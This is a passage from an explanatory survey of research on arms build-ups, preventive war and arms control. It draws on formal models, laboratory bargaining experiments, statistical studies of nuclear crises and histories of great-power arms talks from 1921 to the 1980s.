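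States act on what they expect, so they may fight to stop a weapon that would never have worked, or wait too long because they think a rival is far behind. Bas and Coe think the second mistake helps explain why the United States didn't use force to keep its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to need many years to copy the bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe claim only "some evidence" for this account, and some historians point instead to American military unreadiness or moral doubts about starting a war.

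War can also break out before either side has the new weapon. If both expect a war as soon as one of them gets it, peace today is worth less because it won't last, and the side less likely to get the weapon first has reason to attack now. Bas and Coe suggest that fear of Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, though they acknowledge that this is controversial.

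Another of Bas and Coe's cases is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Māori tribes that had firearms tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, partly, Bas and Coe argue, to prevent them from getting any. The stronger side attacked because it expected its lead to be temporary. Bas and Coe chose these cases to illustrate how the model could work, so the cases don't show how often it applies.

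Their model leaves out agreements not to build weapons. They argue that the states in their cases could not monitor each other well enough to prevent cheating. When monitoring is better, a state can get concessions in exchange for agreeing not to build a weapon.

### Paying a rival not to build

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which can try to build a new weapon. The second state can attack the first, build in response or pay it not to build. Under a payment deal, the first state starts building if the payments stop, and the deal ends if the second state catches it building.

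Suppose A would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war without the new weapon and a 70 per cent chance with it. Trying to get the weapon reduces A's payoff by 0.1 a year and has a 30 per cent chance of success each year. As before, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year and the future has a weight of 0.9. B makes the offers and gives A as little as it can.

If A had no way to build the weapon, B would offer it 0.20 a year, which is what A could expect from a war. If A could build it and there were no deal, A would start building and B would attack. But if B has a 60 per cent chance each year of catching a secret attempt that has not yet succeeded, the formula that Coe and Vaynman derive in their appendix gives a payment of 0.35 a year, just enough to deter A from cheating. That is 0.15 a year more than A would get if it could not build the weapon, even though A never builds it.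 B keeps 0.65, more than the 0.60 it would get from war.

If a more powerful weapon would give A an 80 per cent chance of winning, B has to offer more for a deal, 0.39. The deal is also harder to reach, because A has more to gain from cheating. B would have to catch at least 56 per cent of attempts each year, compared with 35 per cent for the weaker weapon. A state that moves closer to a decisive weapon may therefore be able to demand more in a deal, but find that no other state can trust it to comply.

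The payments also last only as long as A can still build a weapon. If A destroyed its laboratories and dismissed its engineers, B could go back to paying 0.20. A therefore has reason to preserve its latency, the ability to produce a weapon quickly without yet having produced one. This is one possible explanation for Iran's long insistence on keeping its enrichment plants. B would prefer A to give up that ability, but A's payments depend on keeping it.

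### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Arms control deals ought to be common, since arming is expensive and both sides could share the savings. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of the world's output. Even a state that expects to win an arms race should prefer an agreement that gives it the same advantage for less money. Other models explain the rarity of arms control by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't building a weapon by letting inspectors look, and the fear of cheating doesn't explain why states so often refuse.

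In this model, inspections can prevent a deal because they reveal too much. A visit to check a base for banned missiles also reveals how to attack the base. Inspectors may include spies who recruit agents or help to organise a coup. A deal has to let B see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that B would be better off attacking with what it has learned.

In the first example, suppose B's own spies and satellites would catch only 20 per cent of attempts a year, too few for a deal, and inspections would raise this to 60 per cent. B would have to give A at least 0.31 a year, keeping at most 0.69 for itself, to stop A from throwing the inspectors out and starting to build. If the inspections also taught B enough to win a war 85 per cent of the time, attacking would be worth 0.75 to B, more than it could keep under the deal, so A could not trust B to leave it alone. The deal works only if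 inspections leave B's chance of winning below about 79 per cent.

In this model, when there is no deal, A keeps inspectors out to protect its other military secrets, even though everyone knows that it is building. A state with nothing to hide about the banned weapon can have the same motive, so secrecy isn't necessarily a sign of cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes for good, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. That would make the war one of the mistaken preventive attacks that Debs and Monteiro's argument allows for. Iraq may also have seen little to gain from revealing more because it thought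 Washington would keep the sanctions regardless.

Coe and Vaynman's other two cases are the arms competition between the world wars and the one between the superpowers in the Cold War. Britain resisted inspections in the interwar years because it feared they would expose its weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three cases make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. But a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite the danger of spying, so references to that danger in documents don't prove that it was decisive.

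### Technologies that are hard to limit

How bad this trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, and in *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties that affect how easily states can limit one. The first is how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for catching satellites. It also matters whether the two uses share a production process, whether armies deploy the technology in a recognisable way, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version.

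The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have few uses besides launching satellites and delivering warheads, so an inspector who examines one learns little about anything else. Ships are widely used, so an inspector in a shipyard may learn about many vessels that the agreement doesn't cover. A deal needs more inspection when the technology is less distinguishable, and each inspection is more dangerous when the technology is more integrated.

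| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: states have many ways to check compliance | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: agreements almost never emerge |

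Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. States reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in the dead zone. For example, the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Because the study covers all the major weapons technologies, it avoids the bias of picking only famous treaties. But Vaynman and Volpe made qualitative judgements to classify the technologies, already knowing which had produced agreements, and some classifications could have gone the other way. They claim only that technology makes agreements easier or harder, other things being equal.

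These two properties can change as a technology develops, which matters for anyone who plans to build now and negotiate later. A new weapon may start out in a few laboratories that do nothing else. If its owner then uses it throughout its armed forces and economy, inspections will reveal more each year about the owner's other activities. By the time the owner is ready to trade the weapon away, it may no longer be able to let anyone verify that it has given the weapon up.

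## Laboratory experiments and statistical studies

Formal models describe what governments would do if they reasoned as the models assume. Researchers have tested how closely real behaviour follows these models by running bargaining games in laboratories and comparing large numbers of past disputes between states. Abbink, an economist who has surveyed experiments on conflict, notes that a laboratory lets researchers vary one factor while holding the rest constant, but that its artificial setting may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Records of past disputes are much harder to interpret because governments, unlike players in an experiment, decide for themselves whether to build strength, often because they already expect trouble.

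### The trucking game

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known early experiment in 1960, in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining*. Two players each drove a truck to its destination, in opposite directions. The short route had a one-lane stretch that only one truck could use at a time. Each trip paid 60 cents minus a cent for every second on the road, and a player who took the long route lost at least ten cents. The best plan was therefore to take turns on the short route. In some pairs, one player had a gate that could close the short route to the other, while in other pairs both players had gates or neither did.

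Deutsch and Krauss put 16 pairs of women in each condition, all employees of a telephone company. The table gives average earnings over 20 trips, to the nearest ten cents.

| Who has a gate | Player A | Player B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +$1.20 | +$0.80 | +$2.00 |
| Only A | −$1.20 | −$2.90 | −$4.10 |
| Both | −$4.10 | −$4.70 | −$8.80 |

A player with the only gate did better than her opponent, but $2.40 worse than when neither player had one. Player B lost less when only her opponent had a gate than when both did. *The Face of Bargaining* ranks the three conditions in the same order.

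*Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), a popular summary of the research, describes a 1962 follow-up in which players could speak to each other through headphones. They earned no more than silent players, and Deutsch and Krauss found no relationship between how much a pair talked and how much money it made.

The players in 1960 played for imaginary money, and critics suspected that they cared more about beating each other than about their earnings. In 1966 the psychologist Philip Gallo compared real and imaginary money in a version of the game. Pairs playing for imaginary money again lost heavily, but pairs playing for real money made a profit on average. The original losses therefore probably overstate how destructive threats are when people have something to lose. The players also got their gates for free, so the game didn't test whether building a weapon before bargaining is worth the expense.

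### Paying for weapons

In *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019; journal version 2021), Abbink, Dong and Huang had players buy their own weapons with real money. They recruited 228 students in Australia, who each earned about AU$31.50 in an hour. The students played in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. In each round, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1.

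A player could also spend AU$1.50 on a strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 per cent of any later ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did. Nobody could make money by striking, so players who cared only about money, and trusted each other to do the same, would never have struck or bought a rocket, but the students often did both.

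| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, plus money to divide | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

When the players started equal and could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and nobody struck. Each player spent AU$12 to keep the balance and gained only safety, as in Fearon's model of equal rivals.

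Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer but did not reduce spending. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point, but neither player knew it, and all 16 pairs stayed at peace. This seems to conflict with the argument that secret programmes provoke attacks. But in this game, a player who struck without knowing who was ahead risked self-destruction. Players also had no reason to fear a stronger rival's later demands, because the game included nothing to demand.

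In a questionnaire afterwards, 82 per cent of those who had bought rockets in the two equal-start versions said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5 per cent mentioned wanting to strike. Their fear was often justified when rockets were visible, but it also led people with no dispute over resources to spend much of their earnings on weapons.

When one player started half a rocket ahead, nine of the 30 leaders struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the leader held back at first, and the follower overtook and struck. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came at a gap of half a rocket, while most of the pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half. A large lead may therefore be safer than a small one, though some of the pattern may reflect how early the strikes came, since any first-round strike necessarily happened at half a rocket.

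The last version in the table comes closest to building strength before negotiating. In each round, the two players also had a minute to agree on how to divide AU$7, and a strike ended this bargaining for good. Abbink and colleagues thought players might buy rockets to get a larger share, but they found almost no sign that rockets had this effect. In pairs that stayed at peace, about 89 per cent of the bargains ended in an equal split. In one version of their analysis, each rocket a player owned was associated with a demand about three cents higher, but this link was statistically weak. A rocket cost a dollar, and at that rate one bought in the first round would bring in less than 40 cents over the rest of the game.

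This is direct evidence that arms don't automatically win concessions, but the setting made concessions unlikely. An equal split is an obvious answer for two students dividing a sum that neither has earned. The stronger player's threat was also weak, since carrying it out would have cost money and ended the chance of further bargains. A government that could gain territory by force may make a much more persuasive threat.

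### Bargaining while power shifts

Other experimenters have made one player stronger partway through the game. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, based such a game on Fearon's model of preventive war. In each round, player A offered player B a share of a dollar. If B refused, both paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and any later ones. A had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 per cent chance from the second round on.

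Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. At 70 per cent, the condition for preventive war holds, so B should refuse every first offer. At 30 per cent, it does not hold, and B should accept an offer of about 73 cents or more.

Tingley tested this on 72 students, half in each condition, who earned $17 to $24 on average. Once they had some practice, the students refused 63 per cent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it wasn't, a difference that is only weakly significant. Among offers of 70 cents or more, where the model predicts the sharpest contrast, they refused 61 and 35 per cent respectively. A longer expected future made people fight more, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it usually makes them cooperate more.

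The students also fought often when the model predicted peace, partly because player A offered too little, only 63 cents on average even after practice. On their first run through the experiment, the students had refused offers about equally often in both conditions, so they apparently needed time to see the danger in the coming shift. Tingley expects experienced decision-makers to behave more like the practised students, but few governments face a rising rival often enough to get that practice.

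In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested more possible solutions to the commitment problem, with 470 students in Nanjing. A rising player and a declining player bargained in two stages, each over ten tokens. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. If they fought, each player lost five tokens. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting immediately was therefore worth an average of 11 tokens to the declining player, one more than the rising player could hand over in the first stage. The rising player could promise more for the second stage but was free to break the promise.

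| Version of the game | Model's prediction | Fights in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | War | 57% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat before each round | War | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs nine tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs one token | War | 72% |

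The model correctly predicts whether fighting becomes more or less common when the size of the power shift, the power to commit or the cost of fighting changes. It is badly wrong about how much, since it predicts a fight either every time or never. Making the power shift smaller reduced fighting by only 16 percentage points, and part of that drop may be because the rising player also started out stronger in that version.

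In theory, binding promises should have helped the rising player most, allowing it to keep 9 of the 20 tokens. But it earned only 3.6, about the same as without binding promises. Some rising players still offered too little to prevent a fight, and others gave away more than they needed to. The declining player's earnings went up from 10.2 to 11.8.

Allowing players to chat nearly halved the number of fights compared with the main version, although the messages were not binding. In the trucking game, by contrast, talking had no effect. One reason may be that the students in Nanjing had easy compromises to agree on. They could split each stage equally, or the declining player could take the whole first stage and the rising player the second. With chat, declining players rejected an even split in the first stage 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent without it.

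Fighting was much less common when it cost more. When a fight cost nine tokens and the rising player offered all ten tokens in the first stage, the declining player fought only 8 per cent of the time. Abbink and colleagues find the policy implication uncomfortable, because the easiest way for states to make war costlier is to build more destructive weapons.

*The Costs of Conflict* reports an experiment in Nanjing in which players first chose how much to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. They cooperated nearly a third more often when more arms meant more destruction than when the damage didn't depend on arms. But the greater damage fell on both players and didn't change the odds of winning, as real build-ups usually do, so the result doesn't show that one side's build-up would make peace more likely.

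The stakes in these experiments were real but small. In Nanjing, a war usually cost five tokens, worth about 15 US cents. Students may fight over such sums out of curiosity or annoyance, so the overall rates of fighting are a poor guide to what states do. The differences between versions are more informative because the stakes and students were similar in every version.

### Nuclear superiority and the outcomes of crises

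Statistical studies deal with real governments and much higher stakes, but researchers can't assign weapons to governments at random. This is a particular problem in the dispute over whether a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state get its way. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* explains that, on one theory, the nuclear balance doesn't affect important political outcomes, so a rational state has no reason to care if the other side has the advantage.

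Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that nuclear superiority does help states in a crisis. A state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, and the opponent tends to back down first. Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which gave 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal got what they wanted 54 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with the smaller one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later version of the analysis, estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

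Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's article. They examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and states without them about 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no evidence that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective.

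Kroenig counts a state that only wanted to stop its opponent from changing anything as a winner if it succeeded, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for a change. Nuclear weapons might well help a state keep what it has without helping it take more, in which case both results could be right. The threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied are more relevant to building up strength in order to win concessions. But they mainly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, so their study is weaker evidence about the value of adding to an existing arsenal.

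Kroenig's sample also has fewer independent observations than its size suggests, because each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, and a single crisis between several states can supply many pairs. Coding a few crises differently could change the estimate a lot. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev emphasize whether an arsenal could survive an attack rather than which side has more weapons. If they are right, building more weapons than a state needs for a secure ability to retaliate would add little bargaining power.

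Both studies have selection bias. A weak state that expects to lose may give in before there is a crisis or an explicit threat, so neither sample includes the stronger state's success. The remaining targets are unusually determined or think the threat is a bluff. This could make strength look less useful than it is. The opposite bias is also possible if strong states avoid starting disputes they think they will lose.

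*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the results also conflict because different crises work in different ways. This would help explain why the findings change with the choice of cases and how researchers code them. The larger arsenals in Kroenig's study might matter in a crisis where one side could realistically consider a first strike, but be irrelevant in one where neither could.

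### The ability to build without building

The case for building first would be stronger if a state could gain leverage without completing a weapon. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach tested this in *Almost Nuclear* (2015), a study of nuclear latency. Their data, which run from 1939 to 2012, cover plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the hardest steps in making a bomb. In their preliminary analysis, states with such plants were less likely to be targeted in military disputes.

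In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), by contrast, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found few of the security benefits that other researchers had attributed to latency. The two studies are hard to compare directly because latency covers a range of capabilities. An industrial enrichment plant and a laboratory that can separate a little plutonium both bring a state closer to a bomb, but they pose very different threats to a rival.

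Selection also affects studies of nuclear latency. A state with dangerous neighbours has more reason to build an enrichment plant, so the plant may appear to attract disputes that would have happened anyway. But a wealthy state with powerful allies can more easily afford a plant, and may face fewer disputes because of those allies. Researchers can adjust for known alliances and past conflicts, but not for threats that governments perceived and historians have missed.

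Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) comes closer to reconciling the findings. Using new statistics and case studies, he finds that nuclear latency can deter attacks and increase a state's influence, but can also trigger conflict and arms races. It works better when the state restrains itself than when other governments think it is racing for a bomb. If so, the average effect across all states with the technology could easily be close to zero, because some gained from it and others suffered.

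### Expected shifts in power

A test of preventive war needs to measure the shifts in power that leaders expected, because by the time a shift appears in the data it may be too late to prevent it. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated how the balance of power between two states was likely to change. They found that larger expected shifts were associated with more wars, as the models predict.

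Bell and Johnson's study provides better evidence than a list of famous power struggles because it could include pairs of states whose relative power was changing without any war. In a 2017 count cited by Abbink and colleagues, Graham Allison found that war followed in 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. But historians are more likely to remember a rise as a challenge if it ended in war. Bell and Johnson's measure is still a researcher's forecast, and leaders may have expected something quite different, as American leaders did when they overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb.

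If Debs and Monteiro are right, the record also lacks the visible programmes most likely to provoke an attack, because governments don't start them. A study of power shifts that occurred, or that seemed likely from the available figures, will tend to miss those that governments avoided for fear of preventive war. The observed link between shifting power and war could therefore understate how dangerous a sudden build-up would be.

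### Arms races and war

Michael Wallace began the modern statistical debate about arms races with *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his 23 cases. Critics soon objected to this. Paul Diehl used different coding rules in 1983 and found a much weaker pattern. In his data, a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars began without such a build-up.

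Wallace and Diehl both started from disputes that had already broken out, so neither could test whether arms races prevent disputes. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, avoided this problem by identifying arms races within long-running rivalries between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, which is evidence against the view that arms races usually deter.

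Rivals may still race because they expect a war, without the race doing anything to cause it. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of rivals are on very bad terms and have a 50 per cent chance of war, while the other 80 have a 5 per cent chance. If 18 of the hostile pairs and 8 of the calmer ones race, about 36 per cent of the racing pairs will go to war, compared with 6 per cent of the rest, even if racing has no effect. Racing would still look dangerous if it cut the risk by a third for every pair that raced, because about 24 per cent of those pairs would go to war, compared with 6 per cent of the rest.

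By studying only rivals, Gibler and colleagues removed the obvious difference between enemies and friends. Rivals may still differ greatly from one another, and researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. Abbink and colleagues avoided this problem in their rocket game by having a computer choose who got the extra half-rocket. They can be fairly confident that the head start itself made strikes more common, though their finding covers only students who could lose about AU$30.

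## Great-power arms talks from 1921 to the present

Statistical studies of how often build-ups come before wars or concessions rarely include what each side would have accepted before the build-up, but the records of arms talks sometimes do. Old proposals, internal memos and intercepted telegrams show how governments changed their terms as a weapons programme advanced, although they seldom prove that the programme caused the change.

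Two American specialists draw opposite lessons from largely the same talks. David Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, argues in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (2025) that the United States got its best Cold War treaties by arming while it negotiated. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, rejects that view in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020), an article for the Arms Control Association. She thinks people who hold it start from a successful treaty, look back for earlier spending and credit that spending for the treaty.

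### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

In 1916, the US Congress approved a programme of 156 warships, including ten battleships and six battlecruisers. During the First World War, the navy delayed the big ships because it needed destroyers more urgently, and most were still unfinished when the United States invited the other naval powers to Washington in 1921. If completed, they would probably have given the United States the strongest battle fleet in the world.

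On the opening day, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships totalling about 846,000 tons. Half were old, and the rest were unfinished ships from the new programme, on which the United States had already spent more than $300 million. In return, he asked Britain to give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000, and proposed that nobody build another battleship for ten years.

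The 1922 treaty set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain accepted equality with a navy it had long outmatched. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60, but it kept a new battleship Hughes had wanted it to scrap. The United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. The historian John Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that this promise gave Japan a substantial advantage in its own region.

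Budgets explain much of the result. Congress wanted to cut spending and had already called for naval talks, so Hughes was partly offering to scrap ships that the United States might never have finished. Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget, and its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, did not believe Japan could win a building race against the United States. The American programme still mattered because neither Japan nor Britain could be sure Congress would keep refusing to pay for it.

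American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65 per cent but, if necessary, accept 60 in exchange for limits on fortifications. Hughes now knew the worst terms Japan would take, so he had little reason to offer better ones. The telegrams help explain why Japan got 60 per cent instead of 65, though the half-built fleet may be why it was willing to accept a lower ratio at all.

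The battleship limits lasted about 14 years. The powers began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–52

The American government decided to build a hydrogen bomb without making the Soviet Union any offer. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a weapon that might be a thousand times as powerful. A scientific committee led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against an all-out effort to develop it.

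Two of the committee's members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test from a distance and the United States could retaliate against a violator with its atomic bombs. In effect, they were arguing that the response window (the time a compliant party has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive) was long enough.

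President Truman approved development of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. A second proposal came in 1952 from a State Department panel that Oppenheimer also chaired. One member, Vannevar Bush, wanted to postpone the first American test and offer Moscow a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither side could rely on a weapon it had never tested, and each could watch for the other's tests. The administration refused to wait and tested a device of about ten megatons on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

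Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Advisors* that waiting would have been fairly safe because the United States had a large enough lead in atomic bombs to catch up soon after a Soviet test. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, also came to think the government had missed a chance. But Soviet scientists had started work on the weapon before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

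Stalin would probably have rejected the offer, but the United States would have lost little by making it. Moscow had good reason to distrust American proposals, since earlier ones would have preserved the American lead. Maurer's *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) cites the 1946 Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have kept its atomic bombs for the time being while nobody else could build any. In Maurer's account, the superpowers agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 only after the Soviet Union had caught up in atmospheric testing.

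### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In 1967, President Johnson proposed that both superpowers freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defence. The Soviet Union refused. It was behind in long-range missiles but catching up, and American officials believed it was ahead in missile defence. By the early 1980s, Cooper notes, the two had swapped positions: Moscow supported a nuclear freeze, and the Reagan administration opposed one because it thought the Soviet Union was ahead.

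After the refusal in 1967, the United States began a missile-defence programme of its own. President Nixon renamed it Safeguard in 1969 and planned a dozen sites, mainly to protect missile and bomber bases. The Senate came within one vote of cutting off funding that August. A year later, Nixon's officials told Congress they needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Woolf sees a contradiction in using the programme both as a sign of commitment to missile defence and as something to trade away.

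The doubts in Congress also shaped the American offer. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy had wanted all 12 sites. When they realised that Congress would pay for only two, they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. In April 1970, the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea immediately. The Pentagon then heard that Congress might fund more, and asked for four American sites to every Soviet one. The negotiators spent most of a year on this demand before Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

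The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They later reduced this to one site each, and the United States soon closed its only site because it was not worth the cost.

Cooper finds it striking that Moscow signed less than five years after refusing even to discuss such limits. James Cameron's history *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) offers an explanation other than American leverage. By October 1967, before Safeguard existed, a Soviet scientific committee had decided that a national missile defence was technically impossible, and the government cancelled the project, so the Soviet Union could easily give up missile defence. American leverage may still have mattered, because a country that can't build a defence has good reason to stop its rival from building one. But both governments mostly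 gave up systems they were unlikely to build, so neither conceded very much.

The United States held on to a more important technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which allows one missile to carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. It deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, four years before the Soviet Union. During SALT, each side proposed limits on MIRVs that the other was unlikely to accept. The American proposal required on-site inspections. The Soviet one would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons therefore capped missile launchers but not warheads.

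Laird saw an opportunity in this and told Nixon privately that the United States could stay ahead under the agreement by making its missiles more accurate, at very little cost. But Soviet missiles were larger. That had not mattered much when each missile carried one warhead, but larger missiles could carry many more MIRVs. By February 1974, American officials were warning that a Soviet advantage they had considered meaningless could become a threat. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of its heaviest missile, the SS-18, with ten warheads each, or about three warheads for each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos.

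The cap on launchers made the problem worse, because it limited the number of targets but not the number of warheads. The Carter administration planned to protect a new missile, the MX, by moving it among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Cutting the SS-18 force became the main American aim in later talks.

The lead in MIRVs created a new vulnerability that dominated American politics for more than a decade, but the United States kept an overall advantage. In 1980, its submarines, which were hard to find, carried half of its strategic warheads, and its land-based missiles carried only 24 per cent. The Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its warheads on land, so it had more to fear from accurate MIRVs. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that American officials concentrated on the threat to Minuteman and played down the larger threat that their own weapons posed to the Soviet Union.

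### A bargaining chip that its owners came to want

The long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar, was partly a bargaining chip at first. In 1973, Kissinger urged the Pentagon to develop it so he would have something to trade in the second round of SALT. The armed forces had shown little interest until then, but they soon came to value it as cheap, accurate and hard to shoot down. By 1976 the Pentagon was resisting Kissinger's attempts to limit it. President Carter made it more important in 1977 when he cancelled the B-1 bomber and planned to arm older bombers with cruise missiles instead.

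The 1979 SALT II treaty limited the number of bombers that could carry cruise missiles, but only postponed the deployment of long-range versions on land and at sea until the end of 1981. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Critics said it did too little about large Soviet missiles, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of approval. By the late 1980s, American officials considered the sea-launched version "too valuable to trade away".

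A programme that starts as a bargaining chip gains supporters as it develops. Engineers improve it, commanders include it in their plans and politicians cancel alternatives because of it.

### Missiles in Europe, 1979–87

In 1976, the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. The United States had no comparable land-based missile in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. Its European allies worried that if the Soviet Union attacked them, the United States would not respond with its long-range missiles, because the Soviet Union could then strike American cities.

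In December 1979, NATO announced what it called a dual-track decision. It would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and in the meantime the United States would try to negotiate limits. NATO said it needed more modern weapons even if the Soviet Union agreed to limit its SS-20 missiles, so the new missiles weren't purely a bargaining chip.

Moscow first offered to stop adding SS-20s if NATO cancelled all of its deployments. In 1981, President Reagan proposed the "zero option", in which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its intermediate-range ones. The following summer, the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, but both governments rejected it. In December 1982, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to reduce the SS-20 force in Europe to 162 missiles, the number Britain and France had between them.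 Soviet offers improved before any American missiles arrived, which suggests that the threat of deployment had some effect.

The deployment itself had the opposite effect at first. When the missiles began arriving in November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of these talks and of the separate talks on long-range weapons. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) describes how tense that year was. The KGB was searching worldwide for signs that the United States planned a surprise attack. In September, Soviet warning systems falsely reported several incoming missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a malfunction. A NATO exercise in November briefly made some Soviet leaders fear a real attack. The new missiles were only one source of this tension, but some of the risk should be counted as a drawback of the build-up.

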